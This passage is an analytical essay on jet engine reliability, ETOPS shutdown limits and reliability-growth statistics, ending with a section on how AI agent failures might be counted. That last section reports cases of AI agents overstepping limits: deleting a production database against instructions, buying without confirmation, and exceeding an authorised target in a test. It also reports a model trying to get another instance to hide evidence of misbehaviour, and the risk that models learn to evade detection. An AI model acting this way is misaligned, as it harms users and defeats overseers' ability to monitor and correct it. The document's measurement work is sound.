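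Concorde's one fatal crash is weak evidence, but it suggests that the aircraft was probably more dangerous than other airliners, though nobody can say by how much. Downer cites an estimate that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, or about one death per ten million flights. An aircraft with a fatal crash rate that low would have had a 1 in 200 chance of crashing in 50,000 flights. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be only 1 in 20, so the crash could have been bad luck, but that is unlikely.

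The theory needs some adjustment to explain engine shutdowns, because Downer is concerned with catastrophes so rare that no test could measure their frequency. Shutdowns are much more common. At a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet has about ten in a million engine-hours, so engineers can measure the rate directly and soon discover whether they were wrong.

A larger gap in the conventional view is that redundancy largely fails to explain why shutdowns became rare. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying after the first one stops, but it doesn't prevent the first one from failing. Spare components inside an engine may prevent some shutdowns, but redundancy mainly explains why so few shutdowns become accidents.

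Certification has a better claim, partly because it makes manufacturers apply lessons from earlier failures. To get ETOPS approval for a new aircraft without a service record, a manufacturer must show the FAA that the aircraft doesn't repeat design flaws from its previous aircraft. The FAA review lists rules on fuel-tank explosions and low-fuel warnings among the measures already taken against the kinds of severe event it studied. In such cases certification and recursive practice are hard to tell apart, because investigators learn the lesson and regulators then require everyone to apply it.

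The first high-bypass engines allow a rough test of the two accounts. Their design differed sharply from that of the earlier low-bypass engines, and regulators certified both types. In 2001–2012, the high-bypass engines still had nearly six times as many uncontained failures per engine-hour as the low-bypass engines. Missing reports for low-bypass engines may account for part of the difference, but it fits Downer's claim that a large change in design reduces reliability. It also shows that certification did not make the new engines as reliable as the old ones.

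The same figures fit awkwardly with Downer's theory of recursive practice. After some thirty years of service, the first-generation engines remained far less reliable than their successors. Engineers seem to have learned from them but applied many of the lessons to the next generation, perhaps because changing a new design is cheaper than modifying thousands of engines already flying. Downer's theory explains the reliability of a whole line of designs better than that of any one engine.

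The Boeing 777's engine supports the conventional view better. Approval tests exposed the weak turbine vanes before the engine carried passengers, and the manufacturer planned replacements from the start. But a weak vane is the sort of fault a test can reveal, and Downer's doubts concern rarer combinations of events. Certification also depends on recognising how much a design has changed. Hayes and Skogstad cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen when people underestimate changes to a familiar aircraft and fail to review them properly.

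Each account explains only part of the improvement. Certification keeps some bad designs out of service and spreads lessons between manufacturers, but many of those lessons come from investigating real failures. The more slowly designs change, the longer the lessons stay useful.

Downer is pessimistic about other technologies because he thinks aviation slowly perfected one kind of aircraft rather than discovering a general method for making complex machines reliable. In his view, anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. Nuclear reactors, his main comparison, are too few and too varied to build up a similar record. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies that could fail catastrophically.

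This may be too pessimistic for failures that are frequent and mild. If a new technology had thousands of harmless failures a year, engineers could learn from them much faster than the nuclear industry can learn from meltdowns. Downer also distinguishes predicting reliability from improving it. Engineers need a similar predecessor and good data on its failures to predict a new design's reliability. To improve reliability, they must also investigate those failures and change the design, while keeping enough of the design the same for the old lessons to apply.

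Hayes and Skogstad heard this last concern when they interviewed ten experts about bringing AI into aviation. One interviewee said that a manufacturer might spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component, and then not want to change it unless something went badly wrong. The interviewee worried that AI developers would keep releasing new versions before anyone had time to assess how the last one had performed in service.

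## How the shutdown rate decides how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly

If a twin-engine aircraft loses an engine over the ocean, the crew has to reach an airport on the other engine. The longer that takes, the more likely the second engine is to stop too. ETOPS therefore lets these aircraft fly farther from an airport when their engines have a lower shutdown rate. Because it bases permission on a record of reliability, ETOPS might also interest people deciding what AI agents should be allowed to do.

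### From 60 minutes to 330

The 60-minute rule required every point on a twin's route to be within an hour's flight of an adequate airport, at the aircraft's approved speed on one engine in still air. The Caribbean exception of 1977 added 15 minutes. Regulators allowed 120 minutes in 1985, which opened the North Atlantic to twins, and 180 minutes in 1988, which opened much of the Pacific. Some routes were still indirect. In an example from Chiles (2007), a twin flying from Los Angeles to Tahiti within the 180-minute limit has to go 240 nautical miles out of its way.

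The 2007 rule allowed longer diversions. Whichever of the aircraft's systems runs out first sets the limit for these. One such system is cargo fire suppression, which must last 15 minutes longer than the diversion. AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reported that the FAA had approved some Boeing 777s to fly for up to five and a half hours on one engine.

At first the FAA had no numerical standard for engines. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, the agency began with a "fix all problems" approach. It looked at why engines had failed in service, made the fixes a condition of approval, and added more as new problems appeared. Some airlines objected to the constant compulsory upgrades. At the end of 1988 the FAA added the shutdown rate, which let it judge when a fleet was reliable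 enough without further upgrades.

The current limits for the world fleet are 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get the 120-minute approval only if its manufacturer lists fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. The fleet must normally have logged at least 250,000 engine-hours, although the FAA can accept fewer.

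A record of 250,000 engine-hours is not much evidence for such low rates. A fleet exactly at the 0.02 limit would have five shutdowns in that time, but a fleet with twice that rate would still have a 7% chance of five or fewer. The 0.01 limit would allow only two shutdowns, and a fleet with twice the allowed rate would pass about 12% of the time. The FAA therefore examines the causes of shutdowns as well as counting them.

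Each airline also needs its own approval. It normally has to fly the aircraft for a year before it can use the 120-minute limit, and for another year under that limit before moving up to 180 minutes.

### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose a twin-engine aircraft makes an eight-hour flight, its engines have a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, and any diversion takes three hours. The two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours, so the chance that one stops is 16 × 0.00002, or 3.2 in 10,000. The other engine then has to run for three hours, and the chance that it stops in that time is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both engines stop is the product of these, about 1.9 in 100 million flights.

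At 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, roughly the worldwide number in 2004, a flight would lose both engines about once in 140 years. At the 1960s shutdown rate of 0.4, the two chances become 6.4 in 1,000 and 1.2 in 1,000, and their product is 7.7 in a million. With the same number of flights, one would lose both engines nearly three times a year.

The shutdown rate is 20 times higher, but the calculated risk is 400 times higher because the calculation squares the rate. Squaring also magnifies any error in the 1960s rate. If the true figure was 0.13, which is possible given the doubts about its units, the risk would be only about 42 times higher.

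| Case | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120-minute limit | 0.05 | 2 hours | 8 in 100 million |
| 180-minute limit | 0.02 | 3 hours | 1.9 in 100 million |
| 330-minute approval | 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 0.9 in 100 million |
| 1960s rate | 0.4 | 3 hours | 770 in 100 million |

These figures are probably too high for independent failures, because they assume that every shutdown happens as far from an airport as the limit allows (three hours, for example). According to data cited in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the approval tests for the 777, the shutdown rate is 6 to 16 times the average during takeoff and 2.5 to 4.5 times the average during the climb. An aircraft that loses an engine in either phase is usually still close to the departure airport.

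The FAA used a similar calculation to choose the 0.01 limit. Its risk index multiplies the length of the route by the average diversion distance and by the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The agency pointed out that an airliner with the lower rate would have about two shutdowns in its life, and thought it unreasonable to expect both on the same flight.

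The FAA kept the limit at 0.01 for all diversions over 180 minutes. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for three hours to 0.01 for ten. The FAA's own index does rise with distance, but the agency argued that independent failures had become so unlikely that other dangers mattered more.

### When one cause stops both engines

Multiplying the two chances works only if the failures are unrelated. The FAA thought the biggest threat to long flights was losing thrust from several engines because of a common cause, a chain of failures or a lack of fuel.

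In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 left with too little fuel and had to land without power at Gimli, in Canada. In 2001 the crew of an Air Transat Airbus A330 didn't realise that fuel was leaking, and both engines stopped over the Atlantic. The aircraft glided to the Azores. A maintenance mistake can also affect every engine at once. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three after mechanics wrongly installed the detectors for metal chips in the oil. Extra engines don't help much against the weather or a volcano either. Ash from an eruption in Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747.

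Even if few shutdowns have a cause that affects both engines, those few can greatly increase the risk of losing both. Pierre Sprey, a statistical expert consulted by Defense Daily, supposed that one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that would also stop the other engine. On that assumption, the risk is 3.2 in 10,000 divided by 1,000, or 3.2 in 10 million, which is about 17 times the risk from independent failures. The article gives the risk as 3.2 in 100,000, but that appears to be a mistake, since it would require one shutdown in ten to have a shared cause.

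Shared causes are the larger risk on this flight if they account for more than about one shutdown in 17,000. They also make further improvements in the shutdown rate less valuable. Halving the rate cuts the risk of two independent failures to a quarter, but it only halves the risk from shared causes, assuming they still account for the same fraction of shutdowns.

Actual losses of power suggest that common causes dominate. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association reported 25 losses of power on more than one engine per 100 million flights for second-generation engines, 13 times the calculated 1.9. Most of those flights were probably much shorter than eight hours, which makes the gap more striking. The comparison is rough, though, because the count also covers aircraft with more than two engines and some of the losses may have been brief.

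ETOPS also tries to directly prevent failures that could affect both engines through a common cause. Chiles describes a ban on one technician doing the same task on both engines, so that no one can repeat a mistake. The design rules also require a warning when the fuel falls below what the aircraft needs to reach its destination, while there is still enough to divert. Measures like these could prevent a disaster without visibly changing the shutdown rate.

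The rate can also give pilots a reason to avoid shutting an engine down. Defense Daily describes crews reducing an engine they suspect is faulty to idle, which keeps the event out of the ETOPS statistics and may let them finish the flight. This can be legitimate, since an idling engine still supplies electricity and cabin pressure, but it might also let a fault get worse. The article suggests tracking a second rate that includes engines reduced to idle.

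### Approving an aircraft without a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes as soon as it entered service, when there would be no shutdown rate to check. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) made this possible through a process called early ETOPS. The process had five elements: reliable design, lessons from earlier aircraft, testing, demonstrated reliability and a system for tracking problems. The FAA considered none of them sufficient alone.

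The lessons must cover the manufacturer's own aircraft, suppliers' parts and, where the manufacturer can reasonably get the information, similar equipment on other companies' aircraft. Problem reporting starts during development and continues after the aircraft enters service. The world-fleet limit on shutdowns doesn't apply until the new fleet has accumulated 250,000 engine-hours.

For the 777, the tests included 3,000 flight cycles on an engine and 1,000 on a complete aircraft. Such tests are useful for finding parts that are starting to wear or crack, but they can't establish that the shutdown rate is low enough. Even if each engine cycle counted as two hours of flying, an engine with five times the permitted rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours would have a 55% chance of finishing the test without a shutdown.

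European regulators were more cautious. Norris reported that they would allow the 777 no more than 120 minutes when it entered service, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable operation before approving the General Electric version for 180. That isn't a demanding statistical test either, since engines at the 0.02 limit would average one shutdown in that many hours.

Experience with the 777 showed that the tests were valuable, but also that the companies could have learned more from them. After reviewing the results, the FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection of the test engines could have revealed most of the faults that appeared early in service. Inspectors had recorded some worn or damaged parts but treated them as minor deviations, and similar parts later caused shutdowns and diversions.

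The aircraft tests gave little chance to find problems that develop on long flights, such as trapped water freezing, because only 91 of the 1,000 cycles lasted two hours or more. The permanent rules require engineers to take the test engine completely apart, and test pilots to fly long routes and single-engine diversions. A manufacturer that combines early ETOPS with a short service record of at least 15,000 engine-hours can skip part of the flight testing.

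### The Trent 1000 restrictions

Regulators can also lower a limit they have already approved. In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The order covered the Package C version of the engine, of which about 380 were in service on roughly a quarter of all 787s.

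Several of these engines had failed in the previous year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in others. Rolls-Royce then discovered that some compressor blades could vibrate at their natural frequency when the engine ran at high thrust at certain temperatures and altitudes, which gradually weakened them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains why this was especially dangerous on an ETOPS flight. When one engine stops during cruise, the crew normally increases thrust on the other, perhaps for hours. Those were the conditions that damaged the blades, so the first shutdown made a second more likely.

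The order is based on the discovery that the two engines' failures weren't independent, which no count of single shutdowns would have shown. It doesn't cite a shutdown rate above the limit. If the second engine's risk of failure per minute had been constant, cutting the maximum diversion from 330 minutes to 140 would have reduced the chance of it failing during the diversion by a factor of only about 2.4. But fatigue damage builds up with time at high thrust, so the shorter limit may have reduced the risk by more than that.

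Regulators varied the restriction with the condition of the blades. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018) says that a 787 could keep its full permission for up to 300 flights if both engines had new or refurbished blades. In January 2019 the FAA also restricted the 787-8 with an earlier version of the engine, Package B, whose vibration was less severe but still unsafe (Federal Register, 2019). Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement* later announced that the FAA had raised the Package C limit to 180 minutes. Aircraft with redesigned blades could return to 330 minutes.

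### Whether ETOPS made engines more reliable

The FAA says that ETOPS "contributed greatly" to the reliability of engines on twins. The agency says it thought before 1985 that 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best the industry could achieve, but that rates then fell to 0.01 or lower as manufacturers improved designs and maintenance to stay within the limits. This is plausible because a manufacturer whose engine exceeds the limit could lose sales.

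But the timing alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ETOPS. Engines were improving long before 1985, and airlines had reasons other than the rules to buy better ones and avoid shutdowns.

Longer flights could also have lowered the hourly shutdown rate, because so many shutdowns happen during takeoff and climb. Suppose that on a two-hour flight, half the risk comes from these stages and the other half grows with the length of the flight. On a six-hour flight with the same engines, the hourly rate would be a third lower. ETOPS encouraged airlines to fly twins on longer routes, so it could have lowered the rate this way without making any engine more reliable.

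Engines on aircraft with three or four engines also improved, although the ETOPS limits didn't apply to those aircraft before 2007. The airlines' trade association said that their shutdown rates were already far below the new thresholds, which the FAA had calculated at about 0.2 for three engines and 0.1 for four. Engines might therefore have improved without ETOPS, but the FAA thinks these aircraft benefited from work done for twins. For example, a PW4000 repair developed for the twin-engine 767 could also help the four-engine 747.

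ETOPS probably sped up the improvement, particularly by getting fixes into engines already in service. To credit it with the whole halving, we would need a comparison with similar engines that neither flew under ETOPS rules nor received the fixes it prompted, and the FAA doesn't provide one.

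## The mathematics of a falling failure rate

The chart of jet engine shutdowns that Flight Safety Foundation reprinted plots them against total engine hours instead of years. Engineers have drawn such charts since the early 1960s, because a machine's failure rate often falls in a regular way as they run it, find faults and remove them. They call this reliability growth. With a formula for it, they could estimate how many hours a machine must run before its failure rate reaches a target, and judge whether a forty-fold fall is plausible.

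### Duane's straight line

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, studied failure records from five types of equipment under development, including hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each one, he calculated the cumulative failure rate, which is all the failures so far divided by all the hours so far. *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (Duane, 1964) reported that these very different machines had improved at similar rates.

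He plotted the results on log-log paper, on which equal distances along an axis represent equal multiples. The points fell close to a straight line sloping downwards, which corresponds to this formula:

F ÷ T = K × T^(−α)

F is the number of failures in the first T hours, K sets the starting level, and α (alpha) is the steepness of the line. If α is 0.5, running the machine for four times as many hours halves the cumulative rate. Many other engineers found similar lines over the next three decades, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

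The cumulative rate is too high as a measure of how the machine performs now, because it includes early failures whose causes engineers have since removed. Multiplying both sides of the formula by T gives the total number of failures, F = K × T^(1−α). The current rate is the speed at which that total is growing, which is its derivative:

Current rate = (1 − α) × K × T^(−α) = (1 − α) × cumulative rate

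Suppose a new engine fails 10 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing, and α is 0.48. After 10,000 hours it will have failed about 33 times, a cumulative rate of 3.3 per 1,000 hours. The current rate is 0.52 times that, or 1.7 per 1,000 hours.

The failure rate falls more slowly over time because common faults appear first. A fault that stops an engine every 100 hours appears almost immediately. One that stops it every 10,000 hours takes about 100 times as long to find, and removing it lowers the failure rate by only a hundredth as much. This explains why returns diminish, but not why the line should be straight or how steep it should be. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, notes that no theory predicts K or α, so engineers have to estimate them from the machine's own failures or from similar equipment.

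In the 1970s Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army, turned Duane's line into a statistical model. In Crow's version failures happen at random, but the rate at which to expect them changes with the total hours T:

Expected current rate = μ × β × T^(β−1)

Here μ corresponds to K, and β equals 1 − α. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. Treating failures as random lets engineers calculate a margin of error for the rate and test whether the curve fits the data.

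The choice of method can change the answer enormously. Jones's NASA paper, *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, compares the two methods on 56 failures that Crow had used as an illustration. Drawing Duane's line through the points gives an α of 0.283, but Crow's method gives 0.073, because the earliest failures influence it less. Halving the failure rate takes about 12 times the accumulated hours at the first value and about 13,000 times at the second.

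### How many hours a forty-fold fall would take

ReliaSoft lists an α of 0.48 for a "modern dry turbojet", meaning a jet engine without an afterburner, and 0.35 for one with an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. It attributes its list only to "literature" and tests. *Reliability Growth Testing Effectiveness* (MacDiarmid and Morris, 1984), a US Air Force report, gives the lower figure some independent support. The report also gives 0.35 for jet engines in development tests, citing earlier work by Herd. The 0.48 figure deserves less trust because ReliaSoft doesn't identify the engine or the study behind it.

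Cutting the rate by a factor of 40 requires total hours to grow by a factor of 40^(1/α), which is about 2,200 at the higher slope and 38,000 at the lower one. The size of the fall is in doubt, however, and if shutdowns fell only thirteen-fold, from 0.13 to 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, the hours would need to grow by a factor of only about 210 or 1,500.

| Equipment and stage | α | Growth in total hours to halve the rate | Growth in total hours to cut it forty-fold |
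|---|---|---|---|
| Dry turbojet (ReliaSoft) | 0.48 | 4 times | 2,200 times |
| Jet engines in development (MacDiarmid and Morris) | 0.35 | 7 times | 38,000 times |
| Equipment in service, under a reliability warranty (MacDiarmid and Morris) | 0.18 | 47 times | 800 million times |
| Equipment in service, with an improvement programme (MacDiarmid and Morris) | 0.15 | 102 times | 48 billion times |

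Each of the two jet engine slopes describes a single design, mostly during testing, when engineers can change it easily. The airline record combines dozens of designs, most of them already in service when counting began. The in-service figures in the table suggest that improvement is much slower after development ends, but they come largely from military electronics and may not apply to engines.

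A rough calculation shows that the development slopes don't explain the airline record. Suppose the world's jets had run for ten million hours in total when their shutdown rate was 0.4 per 1,000, a low figure, since American aircraft alone logged nearly twice as many engine-hours in 1972. Even at the higher slope, a forty-fold fall would then require 22 billion hours. That is about 200 years of flying at the average pace of 2001 to 2012, whereas the actual fall took about 50 years.

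The fleet therefore seems to have improved much faster than a single design would have. New designs are the most likely reason, because a new engine can start with a lower failure rate than its predecessor had after years of repairs. This agrees with the evidence on uncontained failures, where newer generations of engines accounted for most of the improvement.

Small errors in α also make a large difference to how much testing is needed. The British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, in its chapter *Reliability Growth Models*, gives the example of equipment that fails every 60 hours at first and must improve to one failure every 600 hours. This takes about 9,000 hours of testing if α is 0.40 but only 7,600 if it is 0.41. The manual associates an α of 0.1 with a project that pays little attention to reliability, and 0.6 with vigorous testing and fast repairs.

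But a steep line does not necessarily mean the machine is good. MacDiarmid and Morris cite the observation that α could approach zero for an excellent design, because engineers would have few faults left to find.

### What has to be true for the rate to fall

Running a machine for longer isn't enough to improve it, because people have to notice its failures and promptly remove the causes. An unreported failure makes the measured rate too low and gives engineers nothing to investigate. If engineers save up their repairs and install them all at once, the rate stays flat for a while and then drops, so a smooth curve gives the wrong rate at most points.

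Design changes rarely fix a problem completely. RIAC's *Reliability Growth*, a guide from a US defence reliability centre, estimates that they are 70% effective on average. If that means 70% of the failures from a given cause disappear, a fault that used to stop ten engines a year would still stop three.

Repairs must also not add serious new faults, though some do. MacDiarmid and Morris quote a military handbook's warning about fixes that made other parts fail more often. In their data on 15 types of electronic equipment with in-service improvement programmes, two types had negative slopes, meaning they failed more often over time.

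Finally, people must keep using the machine in the same way. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of American defence testing, gives the example of a system tested first in the cold and then in the heat. Even if engineers fix every fault that the cold exposed, the failure rate may still rise in the heat. ETOPS also changed how engines were used, by encouraging longer flights, though this change could have lowered the hourly shutdown rate.

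Engine makers could meet these conditions reasonably well within a single design. A major redesign violates them, and the British manual advises starting a new line after one. For AI, a software update can violate several of them at once.

### Whether the fall continues

On Duane's line, the failure rate keeps falling indefinitely, although each further reduction takes longer. Duane did not believe this was true of equipment in service. RIAC quotes his 1964 paper as stating that once a finished design has been in use for some time, "its reliability stabilizes at a relatively fixed value".

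Jones argues that the rate usually levels off even during testing. In 14 sets of failure data from two military handbooks, the final failure rate averaged 14.4% of the initial rate, a seven-fold fall. If every design stopped improving at that point, a forty-fold fall would need at least two successive designs, with the second starting about where the first finished.

A cumulative rate can hide this levelling off. Suppose a machine fails 10 times in its first 100 hours and then exactly once every 100 hours. Its cumulative rate falls by 43%, from 1.9 per 100 hours after 1,000 hours to 1.09 after 10,000, even though its current rate hasn't changed since the first 100 hours. A line through those two points has an α of 0.24, so Duane's formula gives a current rate of 0.83 per 100 hours, which is 17% too low.

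Jones thinks something similar happened with Crow's 56 failures. The military handbook reported small but statistically significant reliability growth, whereas Jones concludes that improvement stopped early and the rate then stayed constant. The 12-month rolling rate that regulators use for engines largely avoids this problem because old failures drop out of it.

But 14.4% is a poor estimate of the floor. The initial rate for the 56-failure set depends on a single failure at 0.7 hours, and would have been half as high if that failure had come at 1.4 hours. The final rate is the total number of failures divided by the total time, so it can be calculated for any test, even if the rate is still falling when the test ends, as it was in one of the larger data sets.

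The evidence that failure rates level off early is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular floor. *Modeling Reliability Growth*, a 2025 conference paper by Jones, reports that 9 of the 14 data sets fit a burst of early failures followed by a substantial constant rate. Four showed no improvement. Where there was improvement, it typically involved only about six failures and took up a quarter to a half of the test.

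Researchers at RAND, which did research for the US Air Force, had proposed a different curve with a floor in the 1960s. Gross and Kamins (1967), in *Reliability Assessment in the Presence of Reliability Growth*, were interested in missiles, for which the relevant measure is the chance that a launch succeeds. One of their models is a hyperbola:

Chance of failure at stage k = floor + a ÷ k

Each stage is a round of testing and redesign, and a is how much the chance of failure can still fall after the first stage. If the floor is 5% and a is 40%, the chance of failure falls from 45% at the first stage to 9% at the tenth and 5.4% at the hundredth, whereas Duane's line would continue down towards zero.

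Kamins (1968), in *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, then tried the hyperbola on the accident records of American jet fighters. It followed the trends more accurately than a learning curve, was easier to use, and gave meaningful margins of error. These are good reasons to prefer it for aircraft in service, a case closer to the airline record than a development test is. However, using it requires an estimate of the floor, which is difficult to make until the rate has nearly reached it.

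The RAND work also suggests that a failure rate can fall for many years before it reaches its floor. Kamins found that fighters became safer over years of service, as long as maintenance and improvement programmes continued. Mooz (1976), in *A Second Look at Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, revisited RAND's earlier work with 12 more years of data and found that loss rates kept falling over an aircraft's flying life. Better pilots and procedures could explain part of the decline, so it is only indirect evidence about engines.

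Kamins also found that having a closely related predecessor from the same company may have done at least as much for a fighter's safety as having a second engine. This fits Downer's argument about design stability.

A curve that fits past data can still forecast badly. *Reliability Growth Prediction* (Gates, Gibson and McLain, 1986) applied the Duane and Crow models to 30 pieces of aircraft electronics. Both models fitted most of the data reasonably well, but neither was much use for predicting how a new project would go. The report recommended paying more attention to the causes of failures, and to whether each fix had worked, than to the slope of the fitted line. MacDiarmid and Morris describe an older comparison in which Duane's model had an average error of 68% for airborne electronics in the field, against 7% for an exponential curve.

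### How much evidence a rate needs

Whichever curve is right, an engineer who claims a low failure rate needs enough operating hours to support the claim. The calculation is simplest when nothing has failed. If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

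Running engines for 300,000 hours without a shutdown supports a claim that the shutdown rate is no higher than 1 per 100,000 hours, which is the ETOPS limit for the longest diversions. A ten-aircraft airline with 60,000 engine-hours a year would need five years to reach that total. A single shutdown raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or nearly eight years. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover to support a claim about its failure rate.

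An engine that only just meets the limit, with a true rate of 1 shutdown per 100,000 hours, has a 5% chance of passing this test by running for 300,000 hours without a shutdown. At the GE90's rate of 1 per million hours, the chance is 74%. The test is therefore practical only for engines that are much better than the limit, and failing it does not show that an engine's true rate is above the limit.

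Showing that a rate has fallen is a separate problem. Suppose a fleet has 20 shutdowns in one year and 10 in the next, with the same number of engine-hours in both. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the 30 shutdowns would have been equally likely to happen in either year, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The new rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the old one to 12% above it, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

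With 40 shutdowns followed by 20, the rate has also halved, but a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The new rate is probably between 28% and 88% of the old one. This is fairly strong evidence that the engines have improved, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The fall in American uncontained rotor failures, from 30 in 1972 to 16 in 1981, lies between these two cases. A difference that large would arise by chance roughly 4% of the time, after allowing for the slightly larger number of engine-hours in 1981.

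Improvement becomes harder to prove as machines get better. At 1 shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours, a fleet has about 40 shutdowns in 4 million engine-hours. If the rate then halves, it has about 20 in the next 4 million. The ten-aircraft airline would take 133 years to accumulate those 8 million engine-hours, while the world's Western-built turbofan airliners accumulated that many in less than a month in the 2000s.

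These calculations assume that failures are independent. If a bad batch of blades made shutdowns come in pairs, a drop from 40 shutdowns to 20 would be no stronger evidence of a falling rate than a drop from 20 independent shutdowns to 10.

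## What to count as an AI failure, and per what

An AI system can be unavailable, state something false, leave a task undone, ignore an instruction, delete files without permission or deceive its user. Anyone who wants a failure rate has to decide which of these events to count and whether to divide by conversations, tasks, hours of work or some other measure of use. Engine makers faced easier versions of both choices, since a shutdown happens at a definite moment, the crew almost always notices it, and a written definition settles most disputes.

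### Candidates for the AI equivalent of a shutdown

| Event | Does it happen at a definite moment? | Who would notice? | Would people agree that it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Yes | Nearly everyone using the service | Yes |
| Factual error | Yes, but one answer can contain several | Someone who knows or checks the facts | Usually, except on disputed subjects |
| Failed task | Usually when the work ends | The user, if the result is easy to test | Only if they defined success beforehand |
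| Broken instruction | Often | Someone who compares the work with the instruction | Only if the instruction was clear |
| Unauthorised or destructive action | Yes | Anyone who reads the system's log | Mostly, if somebody wrote down the permissions |
| Deliberate deception | Often not | Possibly nobody | Rarely, because it depends on intent |

Outages are the easiest AI failures to count, but they mostly reflect the provider's computers and networks. A chatbot could answer every question wrongly and still have a perfect outage record. The official count of engine shutdowns has a similar gap, since it leaves out engines that run without usable thrust, but an outage count for AI would leave out most of what people worry about. A single outage can also interrupt a million conversations, so it could count as one failure or as a million.

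Factual errors reveal more about the model, but the error rate depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. If a chatbot's answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

A failed task is closer to what users care about, but it can be hard to tell whether an agent has failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, tested agents on simulated airline customer service. It used only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handled one of those tasks correctly could still have been marked as failing.

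Automatic scoring can also be too generous, since code can pass every test and still be too messy for a company to use. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of AI agent measurements from the research nonprofit METR, reports that performance drops substantially when scorers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

Unauthorised or destructive actions are probably the best match for an engine shutdown. An agent acts through tools, and its provider can log each use. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A log would record the time of each action but not whether the user wanted it, so the count still depends on clear permissions.

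OpenAI has measured something like this in a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and the later GPT-6 Astra 0%. The 48% was measured without Sol's production safeguards, so it doesn't describe the deployed system. The test was designed to provoke violations, so both figures are poor estimates of how often they happen in ordinary use. Astra's true rate could also be above 0%. Even 100 trials without a violation would be compatible with a rate of 3%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials).

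Deception is the hardest failure to count. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described incidents reported by OpenAI in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling count could therefore mean that models had become more honest or better at hiding deception.

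Any count of AI failures needs a rule for mistakes that the agent corrects itself. The FAA doesn't count an engine that relights itself, but does count one that a pilot has to restart. An AI count could likewise exclude mistakes that the agent fixes before anyone relies on the result, and include those that the user has to fix. The rate would then fall as agents got better at correcting themselves, even if they made just as many mistakes. Users would benefit from that improvement, except when an action can't be reversed.

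Destructive actions may be too rare in a small deployment to give a useful rate, but failed tasks are common. Counting the two separately would make sense.

### The Princeton group's four dimensions

Even a perfect count of failed tasks would not show how predictable the failures are. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time, but one always fails on the same 40% of tasks while the other fails at random. The first is much easier to work with, since its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure such differences separately from accuracy, using twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability.

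Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The main metric, outcome consistency, uses the share of runs that succeed on each task, p:

Outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds. The formula divides the variance of a coin toss, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails the same 40% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds on exactly three of five runs on every task scores 0.04, although both are 60% accurate.

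Low scores should be interpreted carefully because each task was run only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2, not zero, because some tasks would split four to one or five to none by chance.

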